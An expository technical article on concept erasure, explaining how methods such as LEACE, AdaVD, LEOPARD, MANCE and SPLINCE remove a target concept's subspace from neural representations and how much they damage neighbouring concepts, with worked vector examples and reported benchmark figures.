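# Removing a concept subspace from neural representations while preserving nearby reference subspaces

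## Concepts as subspaces, and why removing one harms its neighbours

Concept erasure removes a chosen concept from a trained neural network without retraining it from scratch. Engineers use it, for example, to remove gender from the vectors that represent biographies in a classifier, or to stop an image generator from drawing a copyrighted character. Many methods treat the concept to be removed, called the target concept, as a set of directions in the space of the network's internal vectors, and delete whatever lies along those directions. The target's neighbours are the concepts close to it, such as donkey when the target is horse. They usually have components along the same directions, so the deletion damages them too.

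### From word vectors to subspaces

A neural network represents a word, a sentence or an image as a list of numbers called a representation vector. You can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) uses word vectors of 300 numbers each, which the word2vec algorithm learned from Google News articles. The paper scales every vector to length 1 and measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen" and, reflecting a gender stereotype, to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

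To find gender in this space, they took ten pairs of words, such as she and he or daughter and son, and subtracted one vector of each pair from the other. The differences were not parallel, but principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, identified a single direction, g, that accounted for most of the variation, far more than the top direction did for ten random vectors. Any word vector w then splits into a gender part, (w·g)g, and a remainder perpendicular to g. Removing gender from a word means keeping only the remainder. The concept subspace comes from the paper's algebra, which also allows a concept to fill several dimensions.

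Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from words such as nurse but left it in words that are gendered by definition, such as queen and father. They also note that a further step of the procedure can lose information. Making grandmother and grandfather equidistant from every neutral word discards the fact that one can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it. An engineer can exempt such words individually in a dictionary of word vectors, but a projection inside a running network acts on every vector that passes through the layer, so protection for neighbouring concepts has to come mostly from the geometry.

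The broader idea, that concepts in general correspond to directions, goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three claims that researchers make under this name:

- the differences between matched pairs, such as king and queen, all lie in one subspace;
- a linear probe, which is a classifier that works from a weighted sum of a vector's entries, can measure the concept;
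- adding a fixed vector changes the concept, say from English to French, and leaves other concepts alone.

They proved how the three claims connect for concepts with two opposed values, and found supporting evidence in the language model LLaMA-2. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the account to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. Horse and donkey are also concepts of this kind.

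It is still unclear how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the 2023 proofs apply only to a model's last layer, whereas many edits act on earlier layers. They also list concepts that are not linear, such as the days of the week, which GPT2-small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. Whether a concept is linear can also depend on how it is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. Erasure by projection needs a rather strong version of the hypothesis. As Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025)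 explain in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, it assumes that all the information about the concept lies inside one subspace.

That subspace often needs more than one dimension. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, repeatedly searched an image generator for new word vectors that would bring back an erased concept. A new search still recovered the concept about 85% of the time after they erased two such vectors together, but only about 3% of the time after they erased three.

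### Span, angle and projection

The span of a set of vectors is every vector that can be made by scaling and adding them. One nonzero vector spans a line through the origin, and two vectors that are not parallel span a plane. A basis is a set of vectors that spans a subspace and contains no redundant vectors. The concept subspace is the span of the basis vectors representing the target concept. Many methods also use a reference subspace, the span of basis vectors for nearby content that the edit must either leave unchanged or map the target onto. Engineers usually compute these basis vectors from the vectors the network produces when given example prompts or concepts, called anchors.

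Angles measure how much two subspaces overlap. The angle between a vector and a subspace is the angle between the vector and its nearest point in that subspace. For two subspaces, the relevant angle is the smallest one between a vector in one and a vector in the other. If the columns of the matrices U and V hold perpendicular basis vectors of length 1 for the two subspaces, the cosine of this angle is the largest singular value of UᵀV. At 90 degrees the subspaces are perpendicular, and at 0 degrees they share at least one direction. The effect of removing a concept on its neighbours matters most at angles between these two extremes.

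A projection is a linear map P that gives the same result whether applied once or twice, so P² = P. Its kernel is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and its range is the set of vectors it can return, all of which it leaves unchanged. An orthogonal projection is one whose kernel and range are perpendicular. It removes a vector's component in the kernel and keeps the rest. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the concept subspace, the orthogonal projection that erases the concept is I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.

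A projection sends vectors in its kernel to zero and leaves vectors in its range unchanged. In an oblique projection, the kernel and range are not perpendicular. For example, in the plane, the orthogonal projection that takes (x, y) to (0, y) deletes the horizontal direction. The oblique projection that takes (x, y) to (y, y) deletes the same direction, but its range is the diagonal. It therefore preserves (1, 1), which the orthogonal projection does not, but it moves (0, 1) to the longer vector (1, 1). Choosing the kernel of an orthogonal projection also determines its range.

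Whether two concepts are perpendicular depends on the inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles, and training does not single out one correct inner product. Park and colleagues showed in 2023 that one can transform a language model's output vectors by any invertible matrix, make a compensating change to the input vectors, and leave every predicted probability the same, even though the angles between concepts can change. They proposed an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Every oblique projection is orthogonal under some other inner product, so the disagreement about which projection to use is partly about how to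 measure angles.

### Two meanings of "concept subspace"

Researchers build concept subspaces in two ways, and the results can differ a good deal for the same concept.

One way to define a concept subspace is to label each vector, for instance by whether a biography's author is a man or a woman. The subspace then consists of the directions in which the vectors covary with the label, which is the column space of the covariance between vectors and label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) uses this definition in its method, SPLINCE. For a yes/no label, the subspace is a single line along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. A projection that removes this line makes the two averages equal, so no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. This state is called linear guardedness.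 LEACE, a method from 2023, achieves it with the smallest possible change to the vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger note that nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the label.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, but it does not cancel correlations in the data. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which French texts are disproportionately about men, so a probe for French can also pick up maleness. Deleting the probe's direction would then also remove some gender information. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, describe existing removal methods as overzealous because they remove part of the features that the network should use.

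The other way starts from activations, the vectors that the network produces as it runs. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, run a few prompts for the target through an image generator and record the vectors at each layer. They then use singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of the recorded vectors they account for, and keep the top directions that together cover 95%. They use no comparison group at this stage, so the subspace includes generic content that the target shares with its neighbours. According to Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, this content can include the shapes and textures common to cartoon characters, the brushstrokes common to painters, and the general structure of a face. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, faced the same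 problem in image classifiers and removed the shared information from the target's subspace before deleting anything.

Suppose a network encodes horse as a + h and donkey as a + d. Here a is the generic animal content they share, h and d are specific to horse and donkey, and all three are perpendicular vectors of length 1. With donkey as the comparison group, the label-based subspace is the line along h − d, which doesn't include a because both animals share it. Deleting that line turns both animals into a + ½h + ½d, which keeps all the animal content but makes horse and donkey identical. The activation-based subspace, computed from horse prompts alone, is the line along a + h. Deleting it sends horse to zero and turns donkey into ½a + d − ½h, so donkey stays distinct but loses half of its animal content. Which damage is worse depends on the purpose. A fairness researcher wants two groups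 to become indistinguishable, whereas someone removing a cartoon character from an image generator wants the other characters to stay recognisable.

### How the edit reaches an image generator

Many of the experiments concern text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which refine random noise step by step into a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which influence the picture through cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, two weight matrices convert a text vector e into a key, K = W_K e, and a value, V = W_V e. Each location in the unfinished image has a query, Q. The layer compares each query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Roughly, the keys determine where in the image a word has influence,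 and the values determine what it contributes. An engineer can therefore project a concept out of the values each time the model runs, or edit the model permanently by multiplying the projection into W_K and W_V.

Four measures appear again and again in these experiments, and each has limits of its own.

- FID is a distance between two sets of images. Researchers use it to see how much an edit changed the output, and lower is better.
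- The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. It should be low for the erased concept and high for a kept one.
- Retention is how often neighbours still appear, or a detector still finds them, after the edit.
- The recovery rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is how often inputs searched for that purpose bring the erased concept back. Lower is better.

Upman and colleagues reproduce earlier results in which several methods erased the cartoon dog Snoopy. One of them, MACE, trains small add-on modules for each concept. It lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.5 to 20.8 but also changed images of other concepts, with an FID of 118 for Mickey Mouse and 112 for SpongeBob, against 43 for an ordinary dog. More damage to other cartoon characters is expected, but legislators, who have little in common with Snoopy, also had a higher FID than the dog, at 66. AdaVD, which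 removes from each value only its component along the target's value, disturbed all of these concepts far less, and it affected legislators (6.1) slightly more than Mickey Mouse (5.7). Shared directions therefore explain part of the damage, and the rest depends on how the method makes the edit.

Moon and colleagues tested methods for erasing Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and Buzz Lightyear and measured how well the model retained similar characters. The unedited model produced these neighbours recognisably 66% of the time. This fell to 31% after erasure with ESD, which retrains the model to steer away from the target, and to 15% with Receler, which trains add-on modules to erase it. With AdaVD the rate was 67%, but adversarial prompts recovered the target 34% of the time, compared with 1% for Receler. A method can preserve the neighbours by leaving much of the target in place, so retention means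 little without the recovery rate.

### The shared part in three dimensions

Three unit vectors are enough to show the conflict. Let u = (1, 0, 0) be the target concept, v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) a neighbour that also serves as the reference, and w = (0, 0, 1) an unrelated direction. The angle between u and v has a cosine of 0.8, so it is about 37 degrees. The orthogonal projection that removes u sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the other two unchanged.

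| Vector | Before | After removing u | Length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, target | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 100% |
| v, neighbour | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) | 40% |
| w, unrelated | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0% |

A neighbour at angle θ to the target keeps sin θ of its length, which is 87% at 60 degrees but only 17% at 10 degrees. Lee and colleagues mention that random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a network's unrelated concepts mostly lose little, like w, and close relatives lose the most. The change in length also understates the effect on later layers. If a later layer detects the neighbour by taking the dot product with the original v, the result falls from 1 to 0.36. Scaling the shortened vector back up to length 1 would raise the result only to 0.6, because the vector now points in a different direction.

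The removed part of v, (0.8, 0, 0), lies wholly along u. It belongs to both the target and the neighbour, and researchers disagree about what should happen to it. Some think the edit should remove the concept with the smallest overall change to the vectors, as LEACE does, and accept any effect on the neighbours. Holstege and colleagues, with SPLINCE, delete the whole concept but use an oblique projection that keeps one named feature fixed. Upman, Moon and Kodge, each with their colleagues, remove only or mainly the part of the concept outside the reference subspace, so that the shared part stays. Nguyen and colleagues map the concept onto a nearby reference subspace instead of deleting it, so that a prompt for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck.

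## The view that erasure should change as little as possible

Protecting a concept's neighbours requires knowing what they are, and often nobody does. For example, a company that publishes text vectors cannot foresee every task its customers will train on them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, point out that new copyrighted or offensive concepts can appear on an image platform without warning, so even the list of concepts to erase is never complete. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, note that you can hardly constrain an optimisation to keep a vector's other concepts fixed if you don't know what they are.

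Researchers who take this view therefore don't specify a reference subspace, so nearby subspaces get the same protection as everything else. But they can prove that the removal works, because the condition for success involves only the vectors and the target's label, not the choice of reference.

### From many projections to one

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method of this kind, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and deletes the direction that the classifier uses. It repeats this on what remains until no new classifier does better than guessing the most common label. This can take many rounds. Because a classifier's weights compensate for correlations among the representation's entries, they usually point in a different direction from the difference between the two classes' averages, so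 deleting the classifier's direction leaves part of that difference behind. Each round also removes another dimension, along with any other information the network stored there.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaced the loop with mean projection, a single orthogonal projection along the difference between the group averages. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) described spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the covariance matrix between the vectors and the labels. SAL then removes those directions from the vectors, so it also handles concepts with more than two values.

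Mean projection already makes the two averages equal. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) looked for the edit that does this while changing the vectors least.

### LEACE

Let x be a representation vector and z its label, which is 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it does not. Linear guardedness means that no affine predictor, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This must hold for every convex loss function, including the logistic loss usually used to train such classifiers. Belrose and colleagues proved that it holds exactly when the edited vectors have the same average for both labels, or equivalently when the covariance between the edited vector and the label is zero.

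Suppose the two groups have equal averages. Any weighted sum of the entries then has the same average in both groups. If the loss is convex, replacing the predictions within each group by their average never raises the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality. Here that average is the same for both groups, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the original predictor. Now suppose the averages differ, which means that the covariance between the entries and the group label is not zero. Start logistic regression from the best constant prediction. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the covariance, so a small step in the right direction gives a classifier with lower loss than the constant. Requiring that no linear classifier beat the best constant is therefore equivalent to requiring zero covariance, which is a single linear equation.

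LEACE then chooses a matrix A and an offset b that minimise the expected squared change E‖Ax + b − x‖², subject to Cov(Ax + b, z) = 0. Write μ for the average vector, Σ for the covariance matrix of the vectors, and s for the covariance between vector and label. The solution, in the form in which He, Li and colleagues (2026) give it in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

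where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Σ^(−1/2)s. Read from right to left, the formula has three steps:

1. Whiten the vectors: subtract the average and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate.
2. Find the component along the one direction that still covaries with the label.
3. Undo the whitening with Σ^(1/2) and subtract the result from the original vector.

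A concept with K values takes up at most K − 1 such directions.

The projection is orthogonal in whitened coordinates but usually oblique in the original ones, which can be shown for a yes/no label without matrix square roots. Zero covariance requires deleting the direction s but leaves open how much of s to subtract from each vector. If that amount is written g·(x − μ), then g·s must equal 1 so that s itself disappears. The average squared change is the squared length of s times gᵀΣg, and the g that minimises it is Σ⁻¹s/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s). The length of s is only a common factor, so the same g is best for other ways of measuring length, which is why Belrose and colleagues can claim the smallest change for a broad class of norms. If μ is zero, the vectors that stay unchanged are those perpendicular to Σ⁻¹s. They are all perpendicular to the deleted direction s only if s is one of the principal directions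 of the data.

The earlier example has the target u = (1, 0, 0) and its neighbour v = (0.8, 0.6, 0). We also assume that the data have mean zero and variance 1 in each coordinate, and that the label covaries only with the first coordinate. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, LEACE is the orthogonal projection. If only the first two are correlated, with a covariance of 0.5, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the others, which is 0.5 times the second. This prediction is uncorrelated with the label, so it does not need to be removed.

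| Edit | v becomes | Length of v kept | Dot product with original v | Average squared change in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0, 0.6, 0) | 60% | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| LEACE, covariance 0.5 | (0.3, 0.6, 0) | 67% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| LEACE, covariance −0.5 | (−0.3, 0.6, 0) | 67% | 0.12 | 0.75 |

All three edits send u to zero. LEACE changes the data less than the plain orthogonal projection under both correlations, but it preserves more of the neighbour v under only one of them. Under the opposite correlation, a later layer that reads out v gets even less of it than after the orthogonal projection. LEACE minimises the average change over the whole dataset, so any single neighbour can be preserved better or worse than the average.

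Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of large language models to measure how much the models rely on part-of-speech information. They call this procedure concept scrubbing. They also used LEACE to reduce gender bias in the vectors of the language model BERT.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to compute μ, Σ and s. He and colleagues tested what happens outside those limits by erasing attributes such as high cheekbones from the vectors of four image models, using the face collection CelebA. They measured recovery by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On faces of new people, linear classifiers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55. Small neural networks, which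 are nonlinear, averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, so they could still recover most of the information that LEACE hides from linear classifiers.

### AdaVD, a counterpart for image generators

AdaVD, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies the same principle to cross-attention. It needs no labelled vectors, because it takes the target's direction from the target's name. The text encoder reads from left to right, so the vector for the last word of a name, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh", already carries information about the words before it. AdaVD copies this vector to every position of the prompt except the start marker and lets each cross-attention layer convert it into a value vector t. For each value v of the user's own prompt it then computes

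v − (t·v / t·t) t,

which is the orthogonal projection that removes t. It leaves the keys alone, since they mostly govern the layout of the image.

Wang and colleagues found that this projection alone can remove too much from prompts about other things. They therefore multiply the subtracted part by a gate

δ = s / (1 + exp(−p(cos(t, v) − ε))),

where cos(t, v) is the cosine of the angle between the two values, ε is a threshold, p sets how sharply the gate opens, and s (here a plain number) sets the maximum strength. A word whose value points well away from the target's passes almost untouched.

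How much AdaVD removes from a close neighbour depends heavily on the threshold ε. Suppose the neighbour's cosine with the target is 0.8, with s = 1 and p = 40 chosen only for illustration. The gate removes 2% of the shared part when ε is 0.9 and 98% when ε is 0.7. AdaVD thus uses a single threshold instead of a list of neighbours, and treats anything whose cosine with the target exceeds that threshold as the target. The gate can also fail to remove the target if a prompt produces it through values that fall below the threshold. This may partly explain why adversarial prompts could bring the target back in the experiments of Moon and colleagues.

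Erasing several targets takes one more step because the targets overlap, and subtracting each one's component separately would remove their common part twice. AdaVD therefore uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes the target vectors perpendicular by going through them in order and subtracting from each its components along the earlier ones. The perpendicular vectors no longer correspond to particular concepts, so AdaVD expresses the result in terms of the original target vectors before applying a gate to each.

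Wang and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, lowering its CLIP score from 28.5 to 20.3, the lowest of six methods. Images of SpongeBob had an FID of 8.6 and images of a dog 2.3. SPM, which trains a small adapter for each concept, was the next best on both, with 34.7 and 19.6. After Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob were erased together, images of Pikachu had an FID of 6.9, compared with 39 or more for every other method.

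The results for art styles were more mixed. AdaVD erased Monet's style less than ConAbl, which retrains the model. AdaVD lowered the CLIP score from 29.0 to 26.3, while ConAbl lowered it to 24.5. But AdaVD changed the styles of four other painters much less, with FIDs below 9 compared with 132 to 208 for ConAbl.

AdaVD was also fast. It took 22 seconds to prepare to erase ten concepts and generate ten images, compared with about nine minutes for MACE and twenty hours for SPM, although each image took twice as long as with MACE. AdaVD has no theorem like LEACE's, and Wang and colleagues do not establish the combined effect of applying the edits in successive layers. Unlike the method of Upman and colleagues, AdaVD does not look for content that the target shares with its neighbours.

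### Correlated features go with the concept

To remove only the concept, a method must first separate it from other features. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued that methods that rely on a classifier to identify the concept can't be assumed to do this. They proved that even in the most favourable case, where the concept's own features are enough to predict it perfectly, a classifier is likely to use other features that correlate with the concept. They then tested INLP and adversarial removal, which trains a network against a classifier that tries to detect the concept. They used models trained on synthetic text, Twitter posts and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. Neither method removed the concept completely, and in the worst case they destroyed all the features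 the model needed for its task.

LEACE trains no classifier, but the covariance s on which it relies has a similar weakness. He and colleagues show this with 19,237 chest X-rays. The concept to erase is a chest tube, which reveals a patient's past treatment, and the feature that should survive is pneumothorax, the collapsed lung that doctors treat with such tubes. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The covariance between vector and tube splits into

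s = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of images with pneumothorax, and the subscripts 0 and 1 refer to images without and with it. Within each group, c is the covariance between vector and tube, ρ is the share of images with a tube, and μ is the average vector. The last term points along μ₁ − μ₀, the direction that distinguishes images with pneumothorax from those without. It is unrelated to what a tube looks like and enters s only because tubes and pneumothorax occur together, but LEACE deletes it along with the rest of the sum.

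He and colleagues also prove that a better linear eraser would have the same problem. A diagnostic score that depends on pneumothorax and not on the tube must have a higher average among patients with tubes, since more of them have pneumothorax. But linear guardedness requires every linear score to have the same average among patients with and without tubes. A linear score that still detects pneumothorax must therefore also depend on the tube, for instance through a deduction for patients who have one.

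The experiment shows the same effect. After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Before erasure, the classifier ranked untreated pneumothoraces above images with neither condition 89% of the time, and treated ones 95% of the time. After erasure, these rates fell to 81% and 61%, so accuracy dropped most for patients who had both the target and its neighbour. But a small neural network lost only 0.021 of AUROC. SPLINCE, which holds the diagnostic feature fixed, did no better than LEACE here, and their results differed by at most 0.009 once the linear classifiers had been retrained.

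This matters more when the correlation is stronger. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them weakly associated, linear classifiers lost only 0.011 to 0.014 AUROC in comparisons between faces with and without the erased attribute. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, they lost about 0.03 to 0.04. He and colleagues also offer a variant of LEACE that removes c₀ and c₁ but keeps the last term. On the chest X-rays, it cut the loss from 0.176 to 0.042 while revealing about as much about the tube within each diagnosis. To use this variant, the hospital has to specify pneumothorax as the neighbouring concept and label every image in its fitting data for it.

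### Matching whole distributions

Two recent methods try to improve on LEACE without specifying what the edit should preserve. LEOPARD, a density-matching method by Saillenfest and Lemberger, addresses nonlinear recovery. Even when groups have the same average, a neural network can tell them apart by differences in spread or shape, so LEOPARD tries to make their whole distributions match.

LEOPARD learns an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ, where the number of columns of U is the number of dimensions to keep. Training minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the projected groups. This is the sum of the average similarities of pairs within each group, minus twice the average similarity of pairs across groups, where similarity decreases with distance. With the Gaussian similarity that Saillenfest and Lemberger use, the exact discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.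 A second term in the objective keeps the columns of U perpendicular and of length 1. Training this way tends to miss part of the difference between the groups' averages, so the stronger version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE and learns the projection on what remains.

On biographies represented by BERT vectors of 768 numbers, a neural network predicted the person's gender with 99.4% accuracy before the edit. When LEOPARD kept 150 dimensions, this fell to 55.9%, where guessing gives 53.5%, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered both accuracies to 54.1%. With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD preserves occupation better than two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, which ended with occupation accuracies of 55.6% and 51.4%, but the loss is still large.

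Saillenfest and Lemberger favour orthogonal projections because they expect these to preserve the distances between vectors. A projection preserves the distance between two vectors only if they don't differ along the deleted directions, and LEOPARD deletes most directions. To measure how much distances changed between word vectors, they compared the half of the vocabulary nearest to each word before and after the edit. These sets overlapped by 76%, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between word similarities and human ratings fell less, from 0.70 to 0.64.

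Matching distributions does not answer the objection about correlated features. He and colleagues extended their proof for linear classifiers to this case. They showed that if the edited vectors are completely independent of the tube, any score that detects pneumothorax, linear or not, must also differ between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis.

### Staying where real inputs lie

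MANCE takes a different approach to protecting unknown neighbours. Avitan and colleagues assume that real inputs produce vectors only within a thin, curved region of the space, called the manifold. A straight deletion can push a vector off the manifold and damage concepts that nobody was monitoring. Among edits that remove the same amount of the target, those that stay on the manifold should therefore preserve more of everything else.

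MANCE works in rounds, and each round treats every vector separately:

1. It takes the vector's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors and finds the main directions in which they vary. These directions approximate the manifold near that point.
2. A small neural network trained to detect the concept supplies the gradient, the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. MANCE keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the local directions and gives more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary a lot.
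3. It subtracts some of the vector's component along the resulting direction, and limits the move to a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

A new detector network replaces the old one every eight rounds, because an edit that works against one detector may leave signals that another can find. The MANCE++ version begins with LEACE and a second projection that removes the largest differences in spread between the groups.

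Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings. Of these, 39 pair one of 13 language models with the concept of gender, safety or sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). The other 80 test each of 40 CelebA attributes twice, once with the five attributes that correlate most with it as controls and once with the five that correlate least. Leakage is how much more accurate a newly trained neural network is than guessing the most common label. They compared the methods under a budget, which limits how many percentage points of accuracy the control concepts may lose. The table gives each method's averages over the text settings where it stayed within budget.

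| Method | Leakage, 1-point budget | Settings within budget | Leakage, 3-point budget | Settings within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 of 39 | 18.6 | 39 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 of 39 | 13.8 | 39 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold step | 5.7 | 20 of 39 | 9.8 | 30 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 0.0 | 37 of 39 |

The gain was clearest for gender, which correlates strongly with its control concept, profession. MANCE++ reduced gender to chance in 12 of the 13 language models with a budget of 5 points, but in only 3 with a budget of 1 point. On CelebA with the most correlated controls, it kept 19 of the 40 attributes within the tighter of two budgets and 34 within the looser one. Close neighbours are still the hard case, but MANCE++ did far better on them than LEOPARD's results would suggest.

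The version in the table's third row changes two things at once. It follows the full gradient, and it replaces the individual limits on each vector's movement with one fixed step size. Some of the advantage over this version may therefore come from moving each vector by a suitable amount, regardless of direction. The leakage figures were measured with one type of small network, so they don't guarantee the same result with a stronger one. Each CelebA test used only 300 images, so one point of leakage corresponds to three images.

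MANCE also relies on named neighbours, but only to choose which round to stop at. Each round produces a different set of vectors, and the edit itself never uses the control concepts. Avitan and colleagues reported the round with the least leakage among those in which the controls stayed within budget, and they measured both leakage and the controls on the test data. An engineer who doesn't know the neighbours can run the same edit but can't use this rule to decide when to stop.

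## The view that the whole concept should go while a named feature is held fixed

Sometimes an engineer knows which nearby feature must be preserved. A company that screens job applications may want to remove gender from its text vectors, but its classifier still has to recognise professions, many of which are strongly associated with gender in real data. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE (simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation) for this kind of case. It deletes the same directions as LEACE, so linear classifiers cannot recover the concept, but it also holds one chosen feature fixed.

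Holstege and colleagues called the method SPLICE in a preprint and renamed it in their NeurIPS 2025 paper. SPLiCE, with a small i, is an unrelated method that describes an image vector as a combination of a few concepts.

### One more constraint than LEACE

As before, x is a representation vector, z is the label of the concept to remove, and s is the covariance between them. SPLINCE adds a label y for the feature to keep, such as whether a biography describes a professor, and f, the covariance between x and y. If both labels are yes/no, s and f are single vectors. For vectors with mean zero, SPLINCE finds the matrix P that minimises the average squared change E‖Px − x‖² subject to

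P s = 0 and P f = f.

The condition P s = 0, called the kernel constraint, is equivalent to linear guardedness, and LEACE satisfies it too. Many projections delete s, but they differ in their range. LEACE uses the one that changes the data least. SPLINCE adds the range constraint, which requires the range to contain f, and uses the projection that changes the data least among those that satisfy both constraints.

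The range constraint preserves the covariance between y and any score a·x that a later layer computes with fixed weights a. This covariance is a·f before the edit and a·Pf after it, and the constraint makes the two equal. If y records who is a professor, the difference between the average score of professors and the average score of everyone else stays exactly the same, although individual scores can change.

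Holstege and colleagues conjecture that the useful information about y lies along f. They point out that deleting f would leave linear classifiers unable to predict y, by the same theorem that LEACE relies on. A linear classifier therefore needs f, but keeping f may not be enough to preserve how the network uses the feature.

### The closed form

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the solution, which one can write as

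P = W⁻¹ R (NᵀR)⁻¹ Nᵀ W.

- W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), as in LEACE. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.
- The columns of N are an orthonormal basis of all directions perpendicular to Ws, the whitened concept covariance.
- The columns of R are an orthonormal basis of the range in whitened coordinates. This range contains Wf and every direction perpendicular to both Ws and Wf.

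Read from right to left, the formula whitens the vector with W, then uses Nᵀ to take its coordinates in the directions perpendicular to the concept, which removes anything along Ws. Multiplying by (NᵀR)⁻¹ and then R gives the one vector in the range with those same coordinates, and W⁻¹ undoes the whitening. LEACE is the special case in which R equals N, so (NᵀR)⁻¹ is the identity. The inverse exists only if the whitened concept and feature subspaces share no direction, which Theorem 1 assumes.

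For two yes/no labels, SPLINCE also has the simpler form already used for LEACE,

P x = x − (g·x) s,

where g must satisfy g·s = 1, as before, and now also g·f = 0, so that f stays. The added condition has an exact price. In whitened coordinates, LEACE uses the shortest vector whose dot product with Ws is 1, and this vector points along Ws. SPLINCE needs one that is also perpendicular to Wf, so it can use only the part of Ws that lies outside Wf. That part has sin φ of the length of Ws, where φ is the angle between Ws and Wf, so the vector has to be 1/sin φ times as long. The average squared change is therefore 1/sin²φ times that of LEACE.

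The two methods agree only if s and f are perpendicular after whitening. Holstege and colleagues note that being perpendicular in the original coordinates is not enough. For example, suppose the first two coordinates have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5, s points along the first, and f points along the second. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with half of the second, so it moves (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 1, 0), while SPLINCE leaves the point unchanged.

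### The cost of exactness

Take the target u = (1, 0, 0), its neighbour v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the unrelated direction w = (0, 0, 1) again. Let the coordinates be uncorrelated with variance 1, so that whitening changes nothing, and let s point along u and f along v. The conditions on g then give g = (1, −1.33, 0), and SPLINCE becomes

(x₁, x₂, x₃) → (1.33x₂, x₂, x₃).

SPLINCE sends u to zero and leaves v and w unchanged. LEACE, which is the orthogonal projection here, would shorten v to 60% of its length. But SPLINCE also moves (0, 1, 0), a vector unrelated to the target, to (1.33, 1, 0), which has length 1.67.

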